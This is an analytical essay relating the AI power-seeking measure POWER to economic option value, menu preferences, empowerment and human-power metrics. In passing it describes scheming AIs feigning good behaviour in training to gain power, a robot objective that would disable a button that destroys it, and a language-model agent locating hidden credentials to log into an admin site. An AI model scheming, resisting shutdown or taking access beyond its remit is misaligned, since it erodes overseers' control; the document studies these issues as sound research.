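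Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaw. They split real option value into quasi-option value and what they called the pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from acting later instead of now, without learning anything ($V^p(0)-V(1)$). In the forest example it is −1, because the decision-maker gives up the initial payoff. Adding the quasi-option value of 1.5 gives the real option value of 0.5.

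This formula also has limits. In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, a response to an earlier version of Mensink and Requate's paper, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) argued that each side had considered only part of the problem. Fisher considered a planner who would preserve the land even without expecting to learn anything, while Mensink and Requate considered a firm that would invest at once. For Fisher's planner, the two values can be equal if preserving the land now is worth the same whether or not the planner could develop it later without learning more.

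Traeger's general relation covers all of these cases. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

$$\text{ROV}=\max\left\{\text{QOV}+\text{SOV}-\max\{\text{NPV},0\},\ 0\right\}.$$

The formula subtracts a positive net present value because the decision-maker could have gained that much by acting now. It subtracts nothing for a project with a negative one, because they could have rejected it. The result is never below zero, because the decision-maker doesn't have to wait.

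Real option value and quasi-option value are equal when the net present value and the simple option value are both zero. For example, if altering the forest had no initial payoff but still led to a later gain or loss of 3, both would be 1.5. With the initial payoff of 1, quasi-option value is 1.5 and real option value is 0.5. Real option value can also be the larger of the two. If altering the forest costs 1 now and later either gains 3 or loses 1, and someone who waits avoids the initial cost, quasi-option value is 0.5 and simple option value is 1. Because the net present value is zero, real option value is their sum, 1.5.

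Fisher conceded in 2005 that real option value and quasi-option value are equal only in special cases, but the names still cause confusion. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites Traeger's finding that the two are distinct, yet its conclusion treats them as the same. The chapter defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of developing immediately or of preserving forever, whichever is larger. In the forest example with a gain or loss of 3, this gives 0.5, which is the real option value.

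### Which value to use

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) expresses both measures in terms of financial options. Real option value is an option's time value, like the 20 cents by which the stock option's price exceeded the $10 its holder could gain immediately. Quasi-option value is the value of a call option (a right to buy) or a put option (a right to sell), whichever is smaller.

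In the widget factory example, whether learning acts as a call or a put depends on what the firm would plan to do without it. If the firm would otherwise never build, learning adds the right to build if the price rises, which is a call worth $386. If the firm would otherwise build next year whatever happens, learning adds the right to cancel if the price falls, which works like a put and is worth $114. Building next year is the better plan without learning, so learning adds only $114 to what the firm could already expect.

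The 2015 paper concludes that quasi-option value has little practical use, mainly because it leaves out what the decision-maker gives up by waiting. In the forest example, raising the initial payoff from 1 to 2 makes it better to alter the forest now. Quasi-option value stays at 1.5, while real option value falls from 0.5 to zero.

This is a good objection to using quasi-option value on its own, but it is weaker against Traeger's full rule, which reaches the right decision by comparing the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value with the net present value. Traeger accepts that real option value is the more straightforward guide to whether to wait. He prefers the full rule when people also want to see the reasons, because it shows the gain from learning and the loss from delay separately. Real option value combines them in one number, and when that number is zero, it doesn't show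 how close the decision was.

Few studies estimate how much these values matter in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests are worth. In a survey about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, respondents appeared to value the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75 percent of the average amount they would pay for the improvements. The survey had only 158 respondents and did not measure exactly quasi-option value, so the two results are hard to compare.

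### Quasi-option value and the value of information

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better a person's best plan is when they will learn something than when they won't. Quasi-option value is the same difference, except that it assumes the person preserves the forest in the first period under both plans.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value and the value of information are distinct and that one bounds the other. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) show that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information. They consider three cases for a person choosing whether to act now or wait. If the person would wait with or without learning, the two values are equal. If the person would act now in either case, information is worth nothing, but quasi-option value can still be positive. If learning would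 change the decision from acting now to waiting, information is worth less than quasi-option value, because without learning, acting now was better than waiting.

The forest example illustrates two of these situations. When the later gain or loss is 3, the best plan with learning is worth 1.5 and the best plan without it is worth 1, so information is worth 0.5, while quasi-option value is 1.5. When the gain or loss is 1, the decision-maker should alter the forest now with or without learning, so information is worth nothing, while quasi-option value is 0.5.

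The 2015 finance paper says that Hanemann was wrong about the bound because real option value can be larger than quasi-option value. But this treats real option value as the value of information. Real option value also includes the benefit of delay when, even without learning, delaying the project would be better than either going ahead now or never going ahead. In the example where altering the forest costs 1 at first, real option value is 1.5, but information is worth only 0.5, the same as quasi-option value, so the bound still holds.

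### Learning by acting, and partial choices

These results assume that the decision-maker learns the same amount whatever they do in the first period. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) contrast this with cases in which people can learn only by acting. For instance, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. In the forest example, if only altering the forest revealed whether it would bring the gain or the loss, someone who preserved it would learn nothing by waiting. Quasi-option value would then be zero, and altering the forest now would be the better choice whether the later gain or loss was 3 or 1.

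Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are less common in conservation, where the main uncertainty is usually about what an undeveloped place is worth. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting it down. Even when learning requires some development, a small amount may be enough, so the need to learn does not always justify developing everything.

When a planner must develop all of the land or none of it, the tax that corrects for ignoring learning equals the gain from learning. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that this is no longer true when the planner can develop any share of the land. The correct tax then depends on how much learning changes the value of preserving one more acre, not on how much it improves the planner's overall results. He argues that the tax is the better definition of quasi-option value because it shows how learning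 should change what the planner does now.

Under this definition, quasi-option value can be negative unless the problem meets further conditions. Graham-Tomasi proves that it is not negative for a class of problems that includes extracting oil and harvesting a renewable resource. Even for these problems, it is zero, and better information gives the planner no reason to hold back now, unless some possible news would lead to more extraction and other news would stop it.

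## Whether power is an option value

The case for calling power an option value is a short argument with four premises:

1. Power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.
2. An agent has this ability if it can choose what to do after its goal is fixed.
3. Such a choice is worth an expected maximum, which is the average, over goals, of the best the agent could do for each.
4. An expected maximum is what an option is worth.

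It would follow that POWER is the value of an option, and that economists' results about options apply to it. Most of this argument is sound. Its weak point is that it treats an expected maximum as an option's value, while economists usually count only part of that maximum as option value. The premises also don't specify who is uncertain about the goal, which matters a great deal.

### Choosing after the goal is fixed

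Tarsney showed that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without information about its goals, so the first premise needs a stated distribution over goals. A state's power can be an option value only relative to that distribution.

The formula for POWER already lets the agent choose after its goal is fixed, which is easier to see in different notation. For each policy the agent could follow from a state s, let f list the share of its discounted future that it would spend in each state, leaving out the present moment. The shares add up to one. If F(s) is the set of all these lists, then

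$$\text{POWER}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\max_{f\in F(s)} f\cdot R\right],$$

where f·R is the average reward under the shares in f. The maximum is inside the average, so the agent can take a different route for each goal.

The formula doesn't require the agent to get its goal late, though. The goal distribution can describe an observer's ignorance, and Turner and colleagues note that their theorems also hold if the observer knows the goal for certain. So "after" describes the order of the calculation, not necessarily the order of events. The hall in the junction example has a POWER of 2/3 whether the agent got its goal last year or will get it tomorrow, and the timing affects only whether anyone gains from having the choice.

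### Kreps's theorem

The best-known argument for valuing a choice as an average of maximums, rather than by some other measure such as the worst case, comes from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Kreps started from how a person ranks *menus*, sets of alternatives from which the person will choose one later, and did not assume any goals.

In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) illustrate the idea with someone who must commit today to a menu for a dinner several months away. If she already knows what she will want, she ranks menus by their best dish, so she can't strictly prefer a menu of steak and salad to both a menu of steak alone and a menu of salad alone. If she does have that preference, she is acting as if she doesn't know what she will want.

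Kreps's theorem requires three things of her ranking:

- She ranks all menus, and does so consistently.
- Adding dishes never makes a menu worse.
- If adding some dishes to a menu gains her nothing, adding them still gains her nothing after the menu has grown in other ways.

For example, if salad adds nothing to a menu of steak, it adds nothing to a menu of steak and soup. (Someone who wants salad only alongside soup would break this condition, but she wants two dishes, and here she gets one.)

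With a finite number of dishes, these conditions hold exactly when there is some set S of possible tastes, each with its own utility function U, such that she ranks every menu x by

$$V(x)=\sum_{s\in S}\ \max_{b\in x}\ U(b,s).$$

For each taste, the diner finds the value of the best dish on the menu, and then she adds up these values. Dividing the sum by the number of tastes gives an average, so she chooses menus as if each taste were equally likely and she would learn her taste before ordering. Kreps described this as being uncertain about future tastes.

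If we replace tastes with goals and dishes with routes, the formula gives average attainable value. Anyone who accepts the three conditions values menus the way POWER scores states, for some set of goals. The most doubtful condition is that a longer menu is never worse, since people sometimes pay to remove a temptation or to commit themselves.

The theorem doesn't determine what the tastes are. Dekel and colleagues show this with a person who always prefers the longer of two menus. If the dishes are steak, salad and soup, she might have three possible tastes, each valuing a different dish at 2 and the other two at 1. Or her three tastes might value steak at 2, soup at 1 and salad at 0; salad at 2, steak at 1 and soup at 0; and soup at 2, salad at 1 and steak at 0. These two sets have no taste in common, yet they give the same ranking of ordinary menus.

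| Menu | Value with single favourites | Value with full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dish | 4 | 3 |
| Any two dishes | 5 | 5 |
| All three dishes | 6 | 6 |
| Steak, or a coin flip between salad and soup | 5 | 4.5 |
| The same, plus a coin flip between steak and salad | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows show the remedy, which is to put lotteries on the menu. Someone who likes salad best and steak second values a coin flip between them at 1.5 and everything else on that menu at 1, so she gains from having the coin flip added. No taste with a single favourite gains from it, so we can find out which explanation is right by asking whether the person wants the coin flip. More generally, Dekel and colleagues prove that if every taste values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, essentially only one set of tastes fits a person's ranking.

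Lotteries also make it possible to test whether she adds up the maximums. In Kreps's setting, even if she multiplied some of them together, a sum over a different set of tastes would give the same ranking. Once menus contain lotteries, a sum requires *independence*, meaning that if one menu is better than another, mixing each with a third menu in the same proportion doesn't change which is better. A very cautious person, who judges a menu by the taste it satisfies least, breaks this rule. She could be indifferent between steak and salad but prefer a coin flip between them, because the flip gives her some chance of a good dinner whatever her taste. So someone who rejects independence can reject the premise that a choice is worth an expected maximum.

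Two later papers affect how secure this is. In a corrigendum to the 2001 paper, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) found that some of the original axioms were too weak, but the theorem about sums needs no extra axiom if adding options never makes a menu worse. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, showed that the lottery assumptions don't by themselves restrict how a person can rank ordinary menus, although they may when combined with further axioms.

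The version with lotteries fits POWER closely. A list of time shares has no negative entries and adds up to one, so it is mathematically a lottery over states, and a reward function values it at its average reward. Each state in a decision process is then a menu of lotteries, and its POWER is a sum of maximums weighted by the goal distribution. A ranking of menus doesn't determine the probabilities of the goals, so this argument supports the form of POWER but not any particular distribution.

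### Committed value and the flexibility premium

The price of a stock option is also an expected maximum. When the option expires, its holder gets the larger of zero and the share price minus the exercise price. Ignoring interest and any allowance for risk, the option is worth the average of that amount. If "what an option is worth" means its whole price, POWER matches it well.

But quasi-option value and real option value are both differences. To get something comparable from POWER, we have to subtract what the agent could earn by following one plan for every goal:

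$$\text{POWER}(s)=\underbrace{\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_R[f\cdot R]}_{\text{committed value}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_R\left[\max_{f} f\cdot R\right]-\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_R[f\cdot R]}_{\text{flexibility premium}}$$

The committed value is the highest average value, across possible goals, that a single fixed plan can achieve. The premium is how much that average rises if the agent can choose the best plan once it knows its goal. The premium can't be negative, because an agent that knows its goal can still follow the fixed plan.

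The committed value depends only on the average reward of each state. An agent that can never learn more about its reward function gets only this value. It should act exactly as if the average reward function were its real one, a standard result that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall in *The Off-Switch Game*.

For a very patient agent at the junction, the split is as follows.

| State | POWER | Committed value | Flexibility premium |
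|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Hall, with doors to B and C | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Junction | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Here the differences in POWER come entirely from the premium, as they would if POWER were pure option value, but only because every room has the same average reward. In the world with a shutdown state, suppose there is an even chance that the agent wants only to be shut down, and that its rewards are otherwise uniform. Shutdown then has a POWER of 3/4, all of it committed value, because an agent that has shut down has no choices left. The right-hand room has a POWER of only 1/3, with a committed value of 1/4 and a premium of 1/12.

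A state can have high POWER and no premium even if it offers plenty of choice. Suppose room B gives a reward of 0.9 for every goal, while room C gives between 0 and 0.8, depending on the goal. The hall's POWER rises from 2/3 to 0.9, but its premium falls to zero, because the agent would enter B whatever its goal. Removing room C would not make any goal harder to achieve. Similarly, adding 1 to the reward at every step, in every state, raises the POWER of every state by 1 and leaves every premium unchanged.

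Traders split an option's price in a similar way. In the SEC's example, POWER corresponds to the option's full $10.20 price, and the flexibility premium is closer to the 20 cents of time value.

If we treat the goal as the unknown fact, the premium has the same formula as quasi-option value, $V^l(0)-V^p(0)$. Like quasi-option value, it doesn't determine the best choice by itself. If room A were worth 0.7 on average instead of 1/2, someone who would learn the goal only in the hall should turn left, because the 2/3 available on the right is less than 0.7, even though the hall's premium would still be 1/6.

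So the last premise is true of an option's price but false of option value as economists usually define it. Committed value is still part of power, because a guaranteed income makes a person more powerful in the ordinary sense even if everyone would spend it the same way. But results about the value of waiting and learning can apply only to the premium.

### Who gains from the flexibility

Unlike Pindyck's firm, which has yet to learn the price, an agent may already know its goal. The agent described earlier, with rewards of 0.3 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for C, turns right, enters B and gets 0.9 per step. It would get the same 0.9 if room C didn't exist, so in a world this predictable the option of entering C is worth nothing to it. When a distribution has only one possible goal, the average of maximums equals the maximum of averages, and the premium is zero in every state. Turner and colleagues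 note that their theorems cover this case, but the theorems then describe committed value.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, model both how a person ranks menus and what she later chooses from them. Their general principle is that adding an alternative makes a menu better only if there is some chance she will pick it. If she always orders steak when it is available, she misjudged her own tastes when she wanted to keep salad on the menu. By the same principle, an agent that is certain to enter B shouldn't give up anything to keep C open.

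Uncertainty about the world can give room C value as a fallback. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the door to B will be stuck when the agent gets to the hall. Having C available is then worth 0.05 per step, which is 10 percent of 0.5. This is an ordinary option value, but it isn't part of the flexibility premium, which measures only the gain from suiting the policy to the goal. A single policy can include the instruction to enter C if the door to B is stuck, so the 0.05 counts as committed value.

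An agent could also be unsure of its own goals. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, gives two reasons why such an agent might seek power. The first is that it might want to keep its options open until it works out what it wants. The report treats this as an option-value argument and a variant of the more familiar idea that a system would protect its goals from being changed. The second is that it might value power for its own sake, which is a less general explanation because only some systems would have that goal. Of the two, only the agent that is unsure what it wants has a flexibility premium to gain.

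For an outside observer, the hall's premium of 1/6 is a forecast of how much better the agent will do, on average over the goals it might have, than the best single plan would. The observer doesn't collect this gain, but can infer from a positive premium that no single route is best for every goal. The layout alone is therefore not enough to predict the agent's route.

The premium does exist for the principal. A company that will find out next month whether it needs B or C can send its agent to the hall now and give the order later. It expects 2/3 per step this way, compared with 1/2 if it had to name a room today. Like Pindyck's firm, the company is uncertain, will learn more, and can act on what it learns.

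Turner seems to have had a case like this in mind from the start. He told the AXRP podcast (2021) that he had been looking for a way for an agent to preserve its ability to do a range of things, so that it could succeed even if it did not know the human goal it was eventually supposed to pursue.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) builds the principal's uncertainty into an agent's reward. The agent has a current task, such as carrying a box across a room, and will then get a second task that nobody has specified yet. If it breaks a vase on the way, it can't do any later task that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it. The agent earns a bonus proportional to its average attainable value over the possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state. The paper calls this bonus "optionality-based", but it covers all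 attainable value, not just the premium for keeping options open while the task is uncertain. If the only possible future task were to restore the room to its starting state, that premium would be zero because the principal would already know the task, yet the principal would still want the vase intact.

The off-switch game that gives Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper its title isolates the premium. A robot wants to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure how much a certain action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it or switches the robot off. If U is the action's value to the human, switching off is worth 0, and she always decides correctly, then waiting beats the better of the other two choices by

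$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{U,0\}\right]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}.$$

The robot's gain from leaving its off switch alone is again an average of maximums minus a maximum of averages. Suppose U, the action's value to the human, is equally likely to be 4 or −2, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 2, because the human allows the action when U is 4 and switches the robot off when U is −2, so the robot gains 1 by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this gain to the value of information, and it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain of U. Because the robot's goal is to serve the human's interests, the value she gets from having this option is also value to the robot.

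The gain also depends on the human choosing well. If she made the wrong decision a fraction q of the time, waiting would be worth 2 − 3q, so the robot would do better to act at once if she was wrong more than a third of the time. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

The principal also needs an agent that obeys. Suppose the company's agent reaches the hall, ignores the new order and enters the room that suits its original goal. If that goal is unrelated to what the company now wants, the company gets an average of 1/2 per step, the same as if the agent had turned left into room A. The hall's POWER is 2/3 whether or not the agent obeys.

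## Measures that count options instead of valuing them

Calculating POWER requires choosing a goal distribution. We could try to avoid that choice by counting an agent's options without valuing them. Economists took up this idea to measure how free a person is separately from how well off they are. AI researchers have since developed their own versions.

### Ranking menus by size

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu gave the best-known argument for counting in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). They ranked menus by how much freedom of choice each one offers, and assumed three things about the ranking:

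- Every menu with only one item offers the same freedom, since there is nothing to choose.
- Two different items offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which one offers more freedom.

The only ranking that meets these conditions orders menus by their number of items. For example, it ranks steak and salad equal to soup and fish, although the two menus have no dish in common. Steak alone and soup alone are equal, so adding salad to each leaves steak and salad equal to soup and salad. Salad alone and fish alone are also equal, so adding soup to each leaves soup and salad equal to soup and fish. The second condition puts any pair above any single dish, and the third extends the result to longer menus.

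The third condition is the easiest to doubt. Suppose one commuter can only take the train and another can only drive a blue car, so neither has a choice. If each also gets a red car, the condition implies that they still have equal freedom, although one can choose between a train and a car and the other can only choose between two colours of car. Pattanaik and Xu recognized that their condition ignores how similar the items are. Amartya Sen objected that counting also ignores quality, since by that measure a choice among three awful things offers as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones.

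Counting options doesn't fully avoid goals, either. In Dekel and colleagues' example, the diner whose possible tastes each had a single favourite dish ranked menus purely by length. More generally, suppose there are n outcomes and n equally likely goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for a different outcome and 0 for all the others. An agent that can choose among m outcomes can satisfy m of the goals, so its average attainable value is m/n. Counting an agent's options therefore amounts to averaging its attainable value over these equally likely goals.

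Independent uniform rewards also rank menus by size, but each extra outcome then adds less POWER than the one before, and a tenth adds very little. With a count, the tenth adds as much as the second. The difference would matter a great deal for a penalty, which depends on the amounts and not only on the order. (A more cautious approach ranks one menu above another only if it contains everything the other does, and leaves most pairs unranked.)

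### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as a measure of control that needs no goals. It is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing tells us about another, measured in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If A is the action and S′ the later state, the empowerment of a state s is

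$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\ I(A;S'\mid s)=\max_{p(a)}\ \left[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\right],$$

where p(a) gives the probability of each action and H measures uncertainty. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the two terms. The first is large if the agent can end up in many different states, and the second is small if each action has a predictable result. Empowerment depends on the state and on how the world works, not on how the agent usually behaves.

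In the hall with doors to rooms B and C, each door reliably leads to a different room, so empowerment is one bit. In room A, where nothing the agent does has any effect, empowerment is zero. At the junction, an agent looking two steps ahead can end up in any of three rooms, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so it ranks situations in the same order as a count of those states.

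The two measures give different results when the agent's control is unreliable. Suppose each door leads to the wrong room 10 percent of the time. The agent can still reach two rooms, but empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the doors are wrong half the time, empowerment falls to zero, because the choice of door no longer affects which room the agent enters. The flexibility premium from the previous section falls in a similar way, from 0.17 to 0.13 and then to zero. Empowerment is a clear improvement on a plain count, which stays at two throughout.

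But if the doors lead to the wrong room every time, empowerment returns to a full bit. It is the same for an agent that knows about the swap and can go wherever it likes as for one that trusts the signs on the doors and always ends up in the wrong room. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes more generally that relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged, while the success rate of a decoder, which has to work out one variable from another, falls to zero.

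Turner and colleagues give two further cases in which empowerment produces strange results, both because someone has to choose how many steps ahead to look. In the first, the result depends on whether that number is odd or even. For example, an agent might start at a hub and have to alternate between it and either of two side rooms. It can be in two places after an odd number of steps but only one after an even number, so its empowerment at the hub alternates between one bit and zero as the number of steps grows. With uniform rewards, the hub's POWER approaches 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

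In the second case, empowerment misses how choices at different times combine. Suppose an agent chooses tea or coffee in the morning and a walk or a film in the afternoon. In one world, tea commits it to the walk and coffee to the film, while in another it can make each choice separately. Both worlds offer two possible states at each time, so empowerment is one bit at either time in both. If the morning and afternoon rewards count equally and nothing else matters, the best achievable reward averages 0.62 per step in the first world and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues accept that measuring the information between actions and whole sequences of states might fix such cases.

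### Measuring the empowerment of language models

Calculating empowerment directly requires a list of states, which doesn't exist for an agent that browses the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead estimates a related quantity, "effective empowerment", from records of what an agent saw and did. Effective empowerment is how much the agent's current action reveals about its situation at a random later moment, beyond what its current situation already reveals, averaged over the situations it encounters. It is based on the actions the agent actually takes, whereas ordinary empowerment uses whichever mix of actions would reveal the most.

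Their method turns each text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. It then trains a model to match later situations to earlier ones, both with and without being told the action. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action reveals about the later situation. The researchers could calculate the correct values for a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

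Agents with more effective empowerment usually did better at their tasks. When the researchers stopped telling models to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. They also tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on four simulated websites. The rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites. There was no clear relationship on the fourth, a shop, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder than getting to the right page.

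The test most relevant to AI safety was about gaining access. The researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and hid the username and password on another page. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, so the minus sign is an error in the estimate. The method used no information about whether logging in was important or what the agent might do afterwards, which is an advantage of a measure without explicit goals.

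Some high scores had little to do with ability. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the simulated version of Reddit but scored well for empowerment because it went to real websites in 40 percent of its attempts. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93 percent of the time, smaller models scored higher for empowerment than larger ones because they kept making up invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message.

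The measure also depends on goals in a less obvious way. An agent that always takes the same action in the same situation has no effective empowerment, however capable it is, because its action adds no information once the situation is known. Song and colleagues get varied actions by giving their agents many different tasks. The estimator doesn't take those tasks as input, but choosing different ones could change the result.

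### Counting the goals a person can achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want a number that a robot could increase on people's behalf. They count goals instead of states. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, such as all states in which dinner is ready by eight. The person either achieves it or doesn't, so no goal is worth more than another. The robot doesn't guess which goal the person has. Counting goals is a compromise between attainable value and relative reachability, which measures how easily an agent can get to each state.

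Let V(g) be the probability that the person achieves goal g when trying to. Their power, in bits, is

$$W=\log_2\sum_{g}V(g)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

The sum is the effective number of goals the person can achieve. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of k goals has an effective number of k. The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliable success. At ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives an effective number of 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1. Without the exponent, both choices would give 2.

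V(g) is the probability of success for a person who plans imperfectly. The robot assumes that the person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise tends to choose better actions, though not always the best one. It also assumes that the person expects the worst from the robot unless it has committed to something better, which gives the robot a reason to make promises.

Human error limits how many options are useful. Suppose that each item on a menu of k achieves a different goal, and that the person picks the right one with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The best menu has about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ items, which is 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2. The person finds the right item on this menu 53 percent of the time, and the effective number of goals is 5.3. With 100 items, a menu that ordinary empowerment would rank higher, the person finds the right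 item only 17 percent of the time, and the effective number falls to 2.8, which is lower than for a menu of four.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal and was rewarded only for increasing the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot trained on this measure can help a person without knowing their goal, though the test covered only one person in a world simple enough to store in a table.

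Their follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keeps the formula for individual power but derives it from axioms. One axiom requires that power add up when a person faces two unrelated situations at once, which leads to the logarithm. Both papers discount goals that take longer to achieve. When the robot asks a person to confirm an order, the 2025 paper counts only the time lost when inconsistent answers force a restart, while the follow-up also counts the time taken by the final, successful round of questions. If a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and has a γ of 0.99, the robot in the 2025 paper would ask for confirmation twice before obeying, while the one in the follow-up would ask once.

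The follow-up also gives a reason for setting ζ to 2. If a person fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, their power is log₂ k. If chance alone decides and each outcome is equally likely, a ζ of 2 makes their power exactly −log₂ k.

Fairness enters when the robot combines the power of several people, with $I_h$ standing for the power of person h:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

A higher ξ protects the least powerful more. At ξ = 1, two people with one bit each have a combined power of zero. If one of them loses their bit, the combined power is negative however much the other gains. The paper proves that at higher values, no gain to as many as $2^{\xi}-1$ other people (seven at ξ = 3), each starting with one bit, can make up for such a loss. The 2025 paper already included this kind of protection for a pair, so the main addition is the proof that the axioms require a formula of this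 form.

Neither version limits the robot's own power. A robot that does research and shares its findings might gain more power than the people it helps, because only the robot can understand some of the findings. In most of the cases the follow-up paper examines, the robot would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It would often leave a pause button working. The follow-up leaves tests of its revised measure to a companion paper.

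### Identical doors and one excellent door

Suppose an agent has to choose one of several doors and then stay in the room behind it for good. The table compares four sets of doors. Where rewards vary, they are uniformly distributed, and the agent is very patient. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the same number of bits as empowerment if each room is a separate goal and the person makes no mistakes.

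| Doors | Count | Bits | POWER | Flexibility premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rooms with independent rewards between 0 and 1 | 100 | 6.64 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 100 rooms that always share one reward between 0 and 1 | 100 | 6.64 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One room that pays 0.9 for every goal | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100 rooms with independent rewards between 0 and 0.2 | 100 | 6.64 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The second row is the case of a hundred identical doors. If they all led to a single room, empowerment would correctly be zero, because it ignores duplicate actions. But it counts rooms as different outcomes even if they differ only in the number painted on the wall, so a hundred such rooms give the agent 6.64 bits even though nobody cares which one it enters.

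Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the right answer if we treat "being in one of these rooms" as a single goal, but then someone has to decide which differences matter. The follow-up paper notes that goals with many variants can distort the result, and suggests making every state a goal. That avoids the decision, but the hundred rooms would again count as a hundred goals. POWER also requires a judgement about whether the rewards vary together. Once we judge that they do, the extra doors add nothing, so this case favours valuing options over counting them.

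It is harder to judge whether one excellent option gives an agent more power than many poor ones. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can be more useful in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. POWER correctly ranks the single strong option higher, at 0.90 to 0.20, whereas counting favors the poor options because there are more of them.

Now suppose the excellent room is a prison cell so comfortable that it yields a reward of 0.9 whatever the prisoner wants. Its POWER is still 0.90, yet most people would say that the prisoner has no power. Counting options gives a better answer here, as does the flexibility premium, which is zero both for the cell and for the hundred identical rooms. We should use POWER to measure how much an agent can get, and the flexibility premium to measure how much depends on its choices. Counting is meant to measure the second quantity too,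 but duplicate options raise the count without raising the premium.

### The infant with every future open

An infant might become a surgeon, a violinist or a farmer, and each later decision rules out some of these futures. If power were the number of futures still open, people would be most powerful at birth and lose power throughout their lives.

Replacing the count with POWER doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an adult can choose among three careers and an infant among 100, but the infant has to wait 18 years longer to start and gets no reward in the meantime. If the careers have independent uniform rewards and γ is 0.95 a year, the infant's POWER is 0.39 and the adult's is 0.75. At a γ of 0.99, the infant's rises to 0.83, above the adult's, which doesn't change. The lower γ gives the expected answer, but only because of impatience, which is a poor explanation of why infants lack power.

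A better explanation is that infants don't know how to bring about any of these futures. Turner and colleagues propose a version of POWER for imperfect agents that accounts for what an agent knows how to do. In their example, a world has five possible final states. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Once it has learned how to reach three of the states, its POWER is 3/4, and once it can reach all five, 5/6. The agent gains power only by learning, since the world stays the same. By this measure, an infant who acts more or less at random has less power than an adult who knows how to enter three careers.

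Heitzig and Potham's measure also ranks the adult higher, but it exaggerates the difference. An infant who ended up in one of 100 careers at random would have a power of −6.6 bits, compared with −1 bit if there were only two careers. A helpless infant thus counts as less powerful when it has more possible futures, which is hard to justify.

Effective empowerment can fail completely here. If each of an infant's random movements has a different, predictable effect, those movements reveal as much about what happens next as an adult's deliberate choices would. The small models that invented invalid commands got high scores for the same reason.

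## Volatility, correlation and the missing market price

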